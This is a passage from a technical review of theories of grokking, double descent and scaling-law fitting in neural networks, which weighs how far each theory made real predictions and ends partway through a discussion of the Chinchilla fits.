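Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on small transformers learning addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible examples. The most direct prediction was about efficiency, or how much norm a network needs to produce a given logit. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random labels, which follow no rule. They isolated generalisation by training networks on large datasets and checking that over 95% of the output came from the trigonometric method that networks are known to use for this task. The memorising networks needed more norm for a given logit as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed the same amount at every size. Results varied a good deal between seeds, and at the extremes some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

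The researchers made two more predictions about an effect they named ungrokking. The first was that if a network has grokked on a large dataset and then continues training on a subset below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. The second was that the subset size at which this happens should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. Test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, as predicted, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, which confirmed the second prediction. Nine further tasks also showed ungrokking, although on a few of them the transition point varied with weight decay.

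The fourth prediction was semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy in networks trained from scratch near the critical dataset size. The experiment used ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended at middling accuracy. Many others stayed there for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%.

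Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory. Ordinary grokking curves gave little reason to expect that deleting training examples would undo generalisation, and the predictions about sharpness and weight decay could each have failed. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because the theory also allowed one circuit to dominate, so failing to find semi-grokking would not have refuted it. The researchers also suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training. They published the predictions and results together, so readers have to trust them that the predictions came first.

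### Where the critical dataset size came from

All four tests were qualitative. In principle, the critical size could be calculated from the measured efficiencies by finding the size at which the memorising and generalising networks need equal norms, but Varma and colleagues give no formula for it and no value calculated this way. For semi-grokking, they chose sizes somewhat above their "best estimate" and relied on chance differences between seeds to produce an even match. In the ungrokking experiments, the critical size is in practice the size at which accuracy collapses. Counting the location of the collapse as a successful prediction would therefore be circular, but counting its existence, sharpness or independence from weight decay would not.

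The measured critical dataset size can't serve as a calibration because it doesn't carry over to other runs. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked on the full dataset fell to that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The paper's appendix calls the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. Rohin Shah, a co-author, later wrote that their attempts to make numerical predictions had mostly failed. For instance, their simulation assumed a power law between a circuit's norm and its logits, which the measurements seemed to contradict.

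Later researchers have found similar thresholds, again by trying different amounts of data. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on sums of products. The model began to generalise with about 10% of the possible examples when the modulus was 7, and with 20–40% when the modulus was 10. Ootani regards the critical dataset size as the theoretical counterpart of this threshold, but the circuit efficiency theory can't be used to calculate either figure.

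Stopping training too early can also make a threshold look higher than it is. In a preregistered experiment on a task with 113 possible answers, *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) trained 16 networks on 25% of the data. All of them memorised the training data, but none generalised in the time allowed. Some of the networks in the semi-grokking experiment generalised with half that share of the data, after millions of epochs.

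Whether an individual network groks may be unpredictable. Ootani changed the number of processor threads, which affects only how rounding errors accumulate. This changed the outcome for 49 of 300 networks, although the number that grokked rose only from 74 to 81. A theory tested in such conditions should be judged on how often networks grok rather than on single runs.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses independent measurements more directly. It measures how long networks take to memorise and to generalise separately, then tests whether comparing the two times predicts the model size at which grokking begins. When extrapolated, its fitted laws imply that no model of any size would consistently grok on modular arithmetic with a prime modulus above about 168. This would be easy to test with the next prime, 173.

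### Whether rival theories predict the same effects

Ungrokking supports circuit efficiency over rival theories only if they don't predict it too. When the paper appeared, a reader asked in an online discussion which other theories could have made the same four predictions. Shah replied that most theories of grokking are incomplete and don't address most of these results. He thought that theories based on the scale of the initial weights, or on sudden spikes in the loss, made no prediction about any of the four. The reader thought a theory should lose some credit for such gaps, and Shah agreed that it was useful to know where each theory had them.

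Shah argued that two rival theories do conflict with the results. One attributes grokking to the slow learning of a good internal representation. A network that has grokked already has that representation, so removing data should not make the network lose it. This argument seems right for the best-developed version of the theory, which Liu and colleagues published in 2022. In that version, a smaller training set imposes a subset of the original equations, so a representation that satisfied all of them still fits perfectly. The paper's further claim that this theory doesn't explain semi-grokking is less convincing, because a training set can impose only some of the equations, which would allow partial generalisation.

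The other rival explanation is that training moves at random among solutions that fit the data until it reaches one that generalises. If the network can also leave that solution, it should eventually lose its accuracy even if the data stays the same. Shah said this never happened in their experiments, even when they trained for much longer than grokking took.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) later trained networks for up to ten million steps and found that test accuracy eventually dropped sharply while training accuracy stayed perfect. The clearest case was a simple network without weight decay. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reported a comparison run with weight decay, in which test accuracy fell slightly and then levelled off. The main circuit efficiency experiments all used weight decay, so their findings are compatible with the collapse. But circuit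 efficiency doesn't predict the collapse, which also weakens the case against random wandering.

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has some other bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. Until someone measures that bias separately, the suggestion only accommodates the known cases of grokking without weight decay.

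### A learning rate computed from the training set

The representation theory computes its key quantity in advance, from the list of training examples. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues studied a simplified network that learns to add the numbers 0 to 9. It represents each number i by an adjustable vector Eᵢ, adds the vectors for the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder that produces the answer.

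Suppose the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. The answers are the same, and the theory assumes that the decoder gives different outputs for different totals. The network can then fit both examples only if

E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉

so that the four vectors form a parallelogram. Each such pair of examples adds an equation. With enough of them, the ten vectors have to lie at equal intervals along a line, and the network can also add pairs it has never seen. Ten positions have to be settled, but shifting or stretching the whole line breaks no equation, so eight independent equations are enough.

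To find out how quickly the line forms, the theory replaces the real loss with an effective loss, the average squared error in these equations. If R is the list of vectors, training then follows

dR/dt = −HR

where H is a matrix that depends on which examples are in the training set. Each independent way in which the vectors can depart from the line shrinks as e^(−λt), and the values of λ are the eigenvalues of H. Two of them are always zero, for shifting and stretching. The next smallest, λ₃, belongs to the slowest departure, so the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/(λ₃η), where η is the learning rate. If λ₃ is also zero, some other arrangement of the vectors satisfies every equation and the network shouldn't fully generalise.

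The calculation put the transition at about 40% of the possible examples. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to form 95% of the parallelograms also showed a transition at about 40%. The two values agree without a fitted constant, although the experiment was limited to 10,000 steps and networks just above the threshold are slow. The theory also implies that more data speeds up learning by increasing λ₃. The measured times followed this trend but didn't match the predicted values. Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to leaving the decoder out of the theory.

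The paper also estimated each network's accuracy from its trained vectors, and the estimates matched the real accuracy. This supports the idea that the representation determines what the network gets right, but it is less informative than a forecast would be, because both numbers come from the same trained network.

The theory also explains little about the delay itself. It doesn't include a decoder, so it can't account for memorisation and can only estimate when the representation forms. To study the delay, Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates and weight decay and mapped which combinations led to grokking, immediate generalisation, memorisation alone or a failure to learn. The map describes the results of those runs and isn't derived from λ₃.

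The 40% figure is specific to adding single digits. The transformer that generalised on addition modulo 113 was trained on 1,532 examples, only 12% of the full addition table. A better test would be to recalculate the threshold for other tables before training networks on them. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) takes a related approach to final accuracy, arguing that how training examples are spread over classes of equivalent inputs limits the test accuracy a network can reach by grokking, and that choosing the examples differently changes the limit. Researchers can determine this spread from the data before training.

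### A linear model with nothing to fit

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2024) studies a case of grokking simple enough to solve. A "teacher" multiplies random inputs by fixed weights, and a "student" of the same form learns to copy the outputs. An answer counts as correct if its error is below a small threshold. The main parameter is r, the ratio of input dimensions to training examples.

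With few examples, the training inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The student is slow to correct errors in the poorly covered directions, because they add little to the training loss. They count fully in the test loss. Late in training, when r is below 1, both losses shrink at a rate of about 4η(1 − √r)², but the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². The delay is the time the test loss takes to make up that difference:

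delay ≈ ln(1 / (1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

Researchers choose every quantity on the right side of the formula. For 1,000 input dimensions and a learning rate of 0.01, it gives about 40 steps with 10,000 examples and about 56,000 steps with 1,111 examples (own calculation). Levi and colleagues report excellent agreement between their solutions and simulated training, with no fitted parameters. When the accuracy threshold is small enough, it drops out of the formula, which avoids a problem with delay formulas based on the weight norm.

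This theory has passed a numerical test as exact as any discussed here, but it applies to the simplest kind of network, and the paper says it isn't a general theory of grokking. In the model, the student's accuracy jumps simply because its loss, which has been falling smoothly, crosses the threshold. The solution also described a two-layer network with a nonlinear hidden layer fairly well, while results on modular addition were preliminary. *Position* (2025) objects that the assumptions restrict the analysis to networks whose internal features stay fixed, so it can't explain grokking that depends on learning new ones. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) has since extended the rigorous work to ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights.

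### From fixed to learned features

A network's features are the intermediate quantities it computes from its input. In lazy training, the weights hardly change, so the features stay nearly fixed and the network behaves like a linear model that only adjusts how much each feature counts. Rich training changes the features. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* proposes that a network groks when it first fits the data with its initial features and only later learns better ones.

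The paper's main example is a network that learns the square of a single hidden combination of D inputs. Earlier theory implied that learning this function takes on the order of D² examples with fixed features, but only about D if the network learns features. With a dataset between these sizes, a lazy network should fit the training data long before it generalises, and it did. The range of dataset sizes in this prediction comes from theory, though only to an order of magnitude.

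Two settings control the delay. One is α, a factor that multiplies the network's output. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features change slowly. The other setting determines how well the initial features suit the task. For other tasks, the paper measures this suitability by comparing the untrained network's features with the test labels. This measurement doesn't use the network's later performance, so it is still independent.

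Raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, both in the main example and in a transformer learning modular addition. On handwritten digits, changing only α made grokking disappear, with the initial weight norm held fixed. In the main example, networks with larger initial weights behaved like those with smaller ones if α was reduced to match. Kumar and colleagues conclude that *Omnigrok* could produce grokking with large initial weights because such weights make training lazy. Their account also covers the networks whose weight norm rises as they grok.

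Most of these tests are qualitative. For its main example, the paper also derives equations for the full loss curves and compares the results with networks trained on 3,500-dimensional inputs. The equations use only settings known before training. But the main comparison keeps α at 0.1 or below, where the theory predicts little grokking, so it hardly tests long delays. The paper acknowledges that its theory doesn't predict exactly how much data or training time a network needs.

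Later work by Boursier and colleagues has strengthened part of the account. They identify the fast first phase in their proof with the lazy solution, and the slow drift under weight decay with the move to learned features. This suggests that weight decay can trigger the transition without being its only cause. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) objects that neither this account nor the representation theory explains why some networks find useful structure quickly and others late. The experiments with α explain such differences between networks trained with different values of α, but not between two seeds with identical settings.

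### Complexity estimates from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different weight settings give the same outputs. It measures the complexity of a solution by the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as ε^c, and c is called the local learning coefficient. A small c means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so the solution counts as simple. With n examples and an average loss of L, the free energy of a solution is approximately

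F ≈ nL + c log n

and the theory favours solutions with low free energy. If two solutions fit equally well, it favours the simpler one, which might explain why a network eventually leaves a memorising solution.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts the grokking delay. The hypothesis, adapted from chemistry, is that the delay is proportional to e^(βΔF), where ΔF is the change in free energy and β is a constant. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53 and analyzed only the 168 that grokked. The logarithm of the delay fell as ΔF rose, which Lakkapragada counts as agreement with the hypothesis, although the R² was low.

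Even that agreement is doubtful. According to the formula, the slope should equal β, which is positive if it behaves like the inverse temperature it stands for, but the measured slope was negative. This may be a sign error, because the paper also states in words that larger drops in free energy take longer, which could fit a negative slope if drops count as negative. Reaction rates in chemistry also depend on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them, and the paper leaves measuring such barriers to future work. Finally, the key quantity comes from the same trained network, partly after it has grokked, so it couldn't have forecast the delay.

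A second experiment, on small networks that go through several abrupt changes, gave the opposite slope. The slope reversed again with a cruder method of detecting the changes, and Lakkapragada rightly calls the result inconclusive.

The study's tests of the complexity measure itself were more successful. For a linear network that maps 100 inputs to 100 outputs through a bottleneck of width r, the theoretical value is c = 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r² plus a constant, which has the right shape, but its coefficients are about 13–14% too small. For polynomials, the predicted complexity is about half the degree, and the estimates were lower. A likely explanation is that high powers of numbers below 1 are so close to zero that their coefficients barely affect the loss. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials can coincide when their inputs are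 confined to a short interval, but this is impossible because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived the coefficient for a network that does grok. For a two-layer network with K hidden units learning addition modulo p, they predict that the generalising solution has

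c = ½K(3p − 1)

This value comes from the network's design and needs no fitting. Estimates from trained networks rose linearly with both K and p, as predicted. But the estimates depend on the estimation method's settings, so the researchers compare only trends, not absolute values. They also tracked c during training in 100 seeds, estimating it from training data alone. Much like the test loss, c rose to a peak and then fell as the networks began to generalise.

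They interpret this as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler generalising one, but their formulas imply that the memorising solution is simpler. Its complexity has an upper limit of ½Kp, about a third of the value for the generalising solution (own calculation). The two values may not be comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second. The paper also allows that a trained network may use fewer than K effective hidden units, which would lower the generalising value. But if that number has to be estimated from the trained network, the formula no longer predicts complexity from the network's design alone.

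## Double descent and the measurement of model complexity

A theory of double descent must predict where test error will peak. The usual prediction is the interpolation threshold, but the model size at which training reaches it depends on the data, the labels and the number of steps. The theory therefore needs a measure of complexity other than size, and the main proposals differ in how much information they use from the trained network.

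### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error, on average:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

The training procedure includes the network, the optimiser and the length of training, so longer training can raise the effective model complexity (EMC) of the same network. For example, a procedure that can fit up to 20,000 labelled images is underparameterised on a dataset of 50,000 and overparameterised on one of 5,000. The hypothesis is that increasing the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise it when the two are about equal.

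This is at most partly circular. Researchers have to train the network to learn whether it fits the training data, but they don't need its test error, and the definition doesn't require test error to peak where training error reaches zero.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments that move the threshold. Adding wrong labels, randomly cropping and flipping the images, and supplying more examples all make the training data harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger models. When large networks were trained on partly mislabelled images, their test error also peaked within a single run, around the time they fitted their training data. The hypothesis implies that extra data can hurt a model that was past the peak by moving the peak onto it, and some translation models did do worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. These tests concern the direction the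 peak moves, so they hardly depend on the exact value of ε.

### How much the definition leaves open

The predicted position of the peak depends on ε, which Nakkiran and colleagues set to 0.1 "heuristically", saying they have no principled way to choose it. A classifier can therefore get 10% of its training examples wrong and still count as having fitted them. In the experiments with 10% label noise, a network could meet that standard by learning every correct label and ignoring every wrong one. Yet the researchers think that being forced to fit wrong labels damages a network near the threshold.

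They also don't specify the width of the critical regime, the interval around the threshold where extra complexity may hurt. The width depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they say they don't completely understand. Within this interval, the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall, so it is compatible with a peak, a plateau or a steady improvement. Test error plateaued for networks trained with clean labels on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Elsewhere, the researchers write that the peak "systematically" occurs at the interpolation threshold, and OpenAI's summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, says it occurs "predictably" in the critical regime. Both statements are stronger than the formal hypothesis.

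A recent experiment shows how much this freedom can matter. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, fine-tuned pretrained networks with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its rank. The main test used 5,000 images, a fifth of them mislabelled. Training accuracy passed 99% at rank 24, but test loss peaked at rank 64. Counting parameters did not help, because even without the add-on the final layer had 19,300 trainable weights, nearly four times the number of images.

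Nobody could have known to place rank 64 inside the critical regime before seeing the curve. Doubling the training time moved the peak down to rank 32, which is again the direction the hypothesis predicts. But another network, Swin-Tiny, already fitted the training data at rank 1, and its test loss rose steadily with rank. That conflicts with the hypothesis unless the critical regime covers all the ranks tested.

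### Linear regression, where theory gives the peak

In linear regression, researchers can calculate the whole double descent curve. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) considers n training examples with p features each. In the simplest case, the features are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variance. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The model uses the set with the smallest norm, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero.

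Let g be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, signal the squared norm of the true weights, and noise the variance of the label noise. For large datasets, the excess error, the average squared gap between the prediction and the noiseless answer, is

noise · g / (1 − g) when g < 1

signal · (1 − 1/g) + noise / (g − 1) when g > 1

The signal term appears because n examples give information about the true weights in only n of the p directions. If those weights point in no special direction, a share n/p of their squared norm lies in those n directions and the rest is lost. The noise term grows near g = 1 because the model has barely enough freedom to fit the labels, so small label errors produce large changes in the weights. With more features, the model can spread the same correction over many small weights.

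With signal and noise both equal to 1, the formulas give:

| g | Signal term | Noise term | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

The peak is at g = 1, where the formula for very large datasets gives an infinite error. Researchers can find its location by counting parameters and examples, but to calculate the error on either side they also need the signal and the noise. In a simulation, they choose all of these values, so they don't have to fit any. On real data, they would have to estimate the signal and noise. If they estimated the noise from the height of the peak, the formula's agreement with the measured error would be circular.

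The simplest model explains the second descent less well. Always predicting zero gives an excess error of 1 in this example, and no model past the peak does better. If the signal is 5, the best error past the peak is about 3.5, at g ≈ 1.8, well above the 1.0 available at g = 0.5 (own calculation). Hastie and colleagues need a different assumption to explain why the largest models are often the best, for instance that the features are noisy views of a few hidden variables. Error can then keep falling past the peak as features are added, as it often does in neural networks. But they looked for data structures that would reproduce this known pattern, so the match is weaker evidence than the location of the peak. Measuring the structure of a real dataset first would make it a proper test.

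### Tests beyond the simplest model

A random-feature model is a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer, and the first keeps its random starting weights. Hastie and colleagues proved that, for one class of these networks, the error approaches the value given by the linear formula as the network and dataset grow, and they compared their curves with simulations that used only 200 examples. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020) cites a proof by Mei and Montanari that the peak also arises with ReLU units, a standard component of neural networks, and that a ridge penalty on large weights suppresses it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the peak of a random-feature model trained on real images of clothing followed the line where the number of features equals the number of examples. The EMC of that model is the number of features, so researchers don't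 have to choose a tolerance.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, tested a similar counting rule on networks that learn all their layers. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise. Training on n images of d pixels, each paired with m fixed noise patterns, imposes nmd equations. In the random-feature version, the theory puts the peak where the number of trainable weights equals nmd. The researchers then trained U-Nets, the usual networks for this task, with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small pictures of faces. The peak again fell roughly at nmd, which is about 17 million parameters for 2,048 images with eight noise patterns each (own calculation).

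That is a good result for a rule with no fitted constant, but the researchers don't expect it to hold in general, because the equations are strongly correlated and U-Nets reuse the same weights across the image. In the random-feature theory, unlike in ordinary regression, test loss starts to rise when the number of hidden units reaches about n, however large m is, and the peak comes only at nm. Test loss then falls but settles above its earlier minimum, because the model has moved towards reproducing its training images. The U-Nets showed the same high plateau.

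Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, asked whether formulas of this kind can predict test error on photographs. They extracted features from large image networks, some of them pretrained, and ran ridge regression on those features. Their predictor was an older formula called generalised cross-validation:

predicted test error = training error / (average of λ / (λ + vᵢ))²

Here λ is the strength of the ridge penalty and the vᵢ measure how much the training features vary in each direction. All of these come from the training set. The predictions were accurate over a wide range of dataset sizes and penalties, whereas a standard measure based on the norm of the fitted weights could rise while the test error fell. One limit is that the test varied dataset size and penalty strength but did not look for a peak in error as model size grew. Another is that the features stayed fixed.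 On a dataset with 100 classes, the best regression misclassified 19.9% of test images, while fine-tuning the whole network reduced this to 15.9%. The result is therefore as much about kernel learning curves as about double descent.

According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), there is still no full theory of the double descent peak for deep networks that learn their own features.

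### Counting effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that outside deep learning the second descent comes from changing the kind of model partway along the parameter-count axis. In a well-known experiment with decision trees, researchers let a single tree grow leaves until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging several full-grown trees. Test error followed a U or an L as the tree gained leaves, then fell as more trees were added, so joining the two curves produced a double descent. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by starting to add trees earlier. An experiment with boosting, which trains trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, had the same structure.

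Linear regression also changes at the threshold, though less visibly. Curth and colleagues show that, past g = 1, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to compressing the features into n combinations and fitting ordinary regression to those. Extra features improve the combinations without adding fitted coefficients. By separating the two steps, the researchers could move the peak or produce several. These results don't refute Hastie and colleagues' theory, since standard smallest-norm regression always switches at g = 1.

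To put all these models on one axis, Curth and colleagues use the fact that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction at x = s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ

The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. With 100 training examples, a model that copies the label of the nearest example has an effective number of 100. One that averages the labels of the five nearest examples gives each a weight of 0.2, so its effective number is 100 × 5 × 0.04 = 20. One that averages all the labels has an effective number of 1.

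The weights for a test input depend on the training data and the input, but not on its correct label, so the count is an independent measurement. On test inputs, the count falls as trees or excess features are added. Counting on training inputs would miss this, because in linear regression that count stays at n once the model fits all the training data. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the test-input count for trees, boosting and linear regression, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

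But part of this agreement follows from how the count is defined. If the weights are fixed, label noise gives each prediction a variance equal to the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights. The count is therefore a rescaled variance, and variance is one component of test error. In the isotropic example, the count divided by n is g/(1 − g) below the threshold and 1/(g − 1) above it (own calculation). These are the noise terms in the table, so the count has to peak where they do.

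The same effective count can also give different test errors. At g = 0.5 and g = 2 the count is the same, but the excess errors are 1.0 and 1.5. If v is the count divided by n, the excess error is noise · v on the first branch and noise · v + signal/(1 + v) on the second (own calculation). On the second branch, the error is U-shaped in v whenever the signal is larger than the noise. The curve therefore does fold back, but onto a separate branch. The measure explains the peak better than it explains which of two models will have the lower test error.

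### Effective counts for neural networks

Neural networks don't directly give their predictions as weighted sums of training labels, and Curth and colleagues left them for later work. The same three researchers study them in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) by approximating each small training step as linear and adding up the steps. With a squared-error loss, this approximates each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term from the network's initial state. The effective parameters can then be counted from the weights as before.

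They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs. As the networks grew past the interpolation threshold, the count on training images kept rising while the count on test images fell. The two counts diverged similarly as test performance improved in two grokking experiments, one in which the weight norm rises late in training and one based on *Omnigrok*.

The method extends to small neural networks. The approximation is good only when the steps are small, so the researchers had to lower the learning rate in one grokking experiment, which made the delay less dramatic. The method also requires gradients for every training and test example at every step, which is probably too much computation for very large networks. Because the count comes from a completed training run, it can help predict that network's test performance without labels but can't forecast the peak before training.

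*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) proposes an alternative measure, effective dimensionality, which roughly counts how many directions among the parameters the training data determine well. It also needs no test data, and it tracked test performance in linear models and deep networks with nearly zero training loss. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses it to argue that double descent is neither new nor specific to deep learning, since larger models past the peak can be easier to compress. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression the measure doesn't fall past the threshold, so it can't explain the second descent there. The disagreement may depend on how firmly the data must determine a direction for it to count, which would be another setting to fix in advance.

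Other accounts have far more adjustable parameters. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) describes a network as a mixture of three patterns, each with its own learning speed, starting time, maximum success on the training data and ability to generalise. With these twelve parameters, the model can produce both a grokking curve and a double descent curve, which is little evidence for its explanation of either. But the paper's idea that model size acts like training time led to a new prediction, that grokking should also appear as networks get larger, and it did in transformers learning modular division.

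### Whether the peak matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that double descent matters much outside research. They note that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and suggest that regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, may be the reason. Theory supports them in simple cases. In the isotropic model, a well-chosen ridge penalty gives a lower error than no penalty at every ratio of parameters to examples, and ordinary cross-validation can find that penalty.

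Stopping training early usually removes the peak as well. Nakkiran and colleagues regard this as consistent with their hypothesis, because a network that stops before it fits the data never reaches the threshold. That is fair, but it means that most practical training can't test the hypothesis where it makes its most distinctive prediction. They found one exception, in which networks trained on clean CIFAR-100 images still showed a peak even when training stopped at the best possible time.

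Ma's fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to everyday practice, showed a large peak. Test loss rose from 1.57 at rank 1 to 2.10 at rank 64, then fell to only 1.95 at rank 768, the largest tested. The rise was even larger when the label errors were real mistakes by human annotators rather than artificial ones. With clean labels, the loss increased mildly and steadily. The loss of a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 5,000 partly mislabelled news items also peaked, then fell below its earlier minimum. But at every rank tested, the model did worse than it did with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers.

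Choosing the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time on a clean validation set reduced the rise in the main experiment from 0.53 to 0.16. Every model chosen this way had stopped training before it fit its training data. The peak is therefore a risk for someone who trains to completion on a small dataset with wrong labels, but holding back a few hundred or a few thousand reliable examples for validation avoids most of it.

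In diffusion models, the peak may be missing for a different reason. Each image appears with around 2,000 noise patterns during training. If the counting rule held at that scale, the peak for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would lie at roughly 300 billion parameters (own calculation), far more than the networks trained on that dataset have. Those networks would still be on the rising part of the curve, where overfitting already does harm. In the experiments by Urfin and colleagues, early stopping removed the peak from the test loss, and larger networks then did better throughout. A standard image-quality score still showed double descent in these networks. The researchers suspect that choosing the stopping time by that score would remove it too.

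## Fitted scaling curves and extrapolation to larger models

Before training a large language model, a developer wants to know how low its loss will go. The usual way to find out is to train many smaller models, fit a scaling law to their losses and extend the curve. The best-known formula comes from the Chinchilla study, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

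N is again the number of parameters and E is the loss floor. The new term, B/D^β, is the loss due to limited training text, where D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words).

### How researchers fit the five constants

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used a program to find the values of E, A, α, B and β that brought the formula closest to the measured losses. The program compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so a 1% error counted equally at any loss. It also gave large errors less weight than squaring them would, so a few unusual runs couldn't dominate the fit. This kind of search improves the fit step by step from a starting point and can get stuck before reaching the best values, so the standard procedure repeats it from 4,500 starting points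 and keeps the best result.

Using a fitted scaling curve to forecast the loss of larger models is ordinary calibration, and training those models can prove the forecast wrong. But the fit can't show why loss falls at that rate, because the fitting program returns an exponent regardless of what produced the losses.

### Two curves through the same points

Even a close fit can leave the constants poorly determined, because a lower floor can compensate for a smaller exponent. Suppose the true losses follow 2 + D^(−1/3), and a researcher measures them at D = 1, 10 and 100. The curve 1.907 + 1.089·D^(−0.28) matches all three losses to within about 0.014.

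| D | True loss | Alternative curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.996 |
| 10 | 2.464 | 2.479 |
| 100 | 2.215 | 2.207 |
| 1,000 | 2.100 | 2.064 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.010 | 1.930 |

If repeated runs differed by 0.014, the first three points would not be enough to tell the curves apart. At a million, the curves differ by 0.08. Beyond D ≈ 6,500, the alternative curve lies below 2, while the true loss always stays above 2.

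The error looks much worse when the alternative curve is used to estimate how much data a target loss requires. The true loss reaches 2.01 at D = 1,000,000, but the alternative curve reaches it at about 4,500, which is too low by a factor of 220 (own calculation). One more measurement at D = 1,000, where the gap is 0.036, would distinguish the curves better than several extra points between 1 and 100.

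### Refitting the Chinchilla data

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated Hoffmann and colleagues' fit using data recovered from a published chart, where each dot's colour shows a run's loss to within about 0.01. Their fit to 240 runs gave constants for the data term that were very different from Hoffmann and colleagues'. The predictions in the last three rows are this report's own calculations.

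| | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| Model size exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss: 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| Predicted loss: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss: 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.795 | 1.878 |

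The original paper rounded the data exponent to 0.28, which by itself changed the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Even without rounding, its constants fitted clearly worse than the new ones. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that this was because their program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, so the search stopped before it reached the best fit.

The two curves agree almost perfectly for a medium-sized model but separate at larger sizes. For the largest model in the table, the original curve predicts a loss below the refit's floor. Some of the refit's constants are also uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value, because a larger B can offset a larger β over the sizes tested.

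The exponents also affect how a developer should divide a computing budget. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget C a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. According to the formula, the best model size grows as C^a, where

a = β / (α + β)

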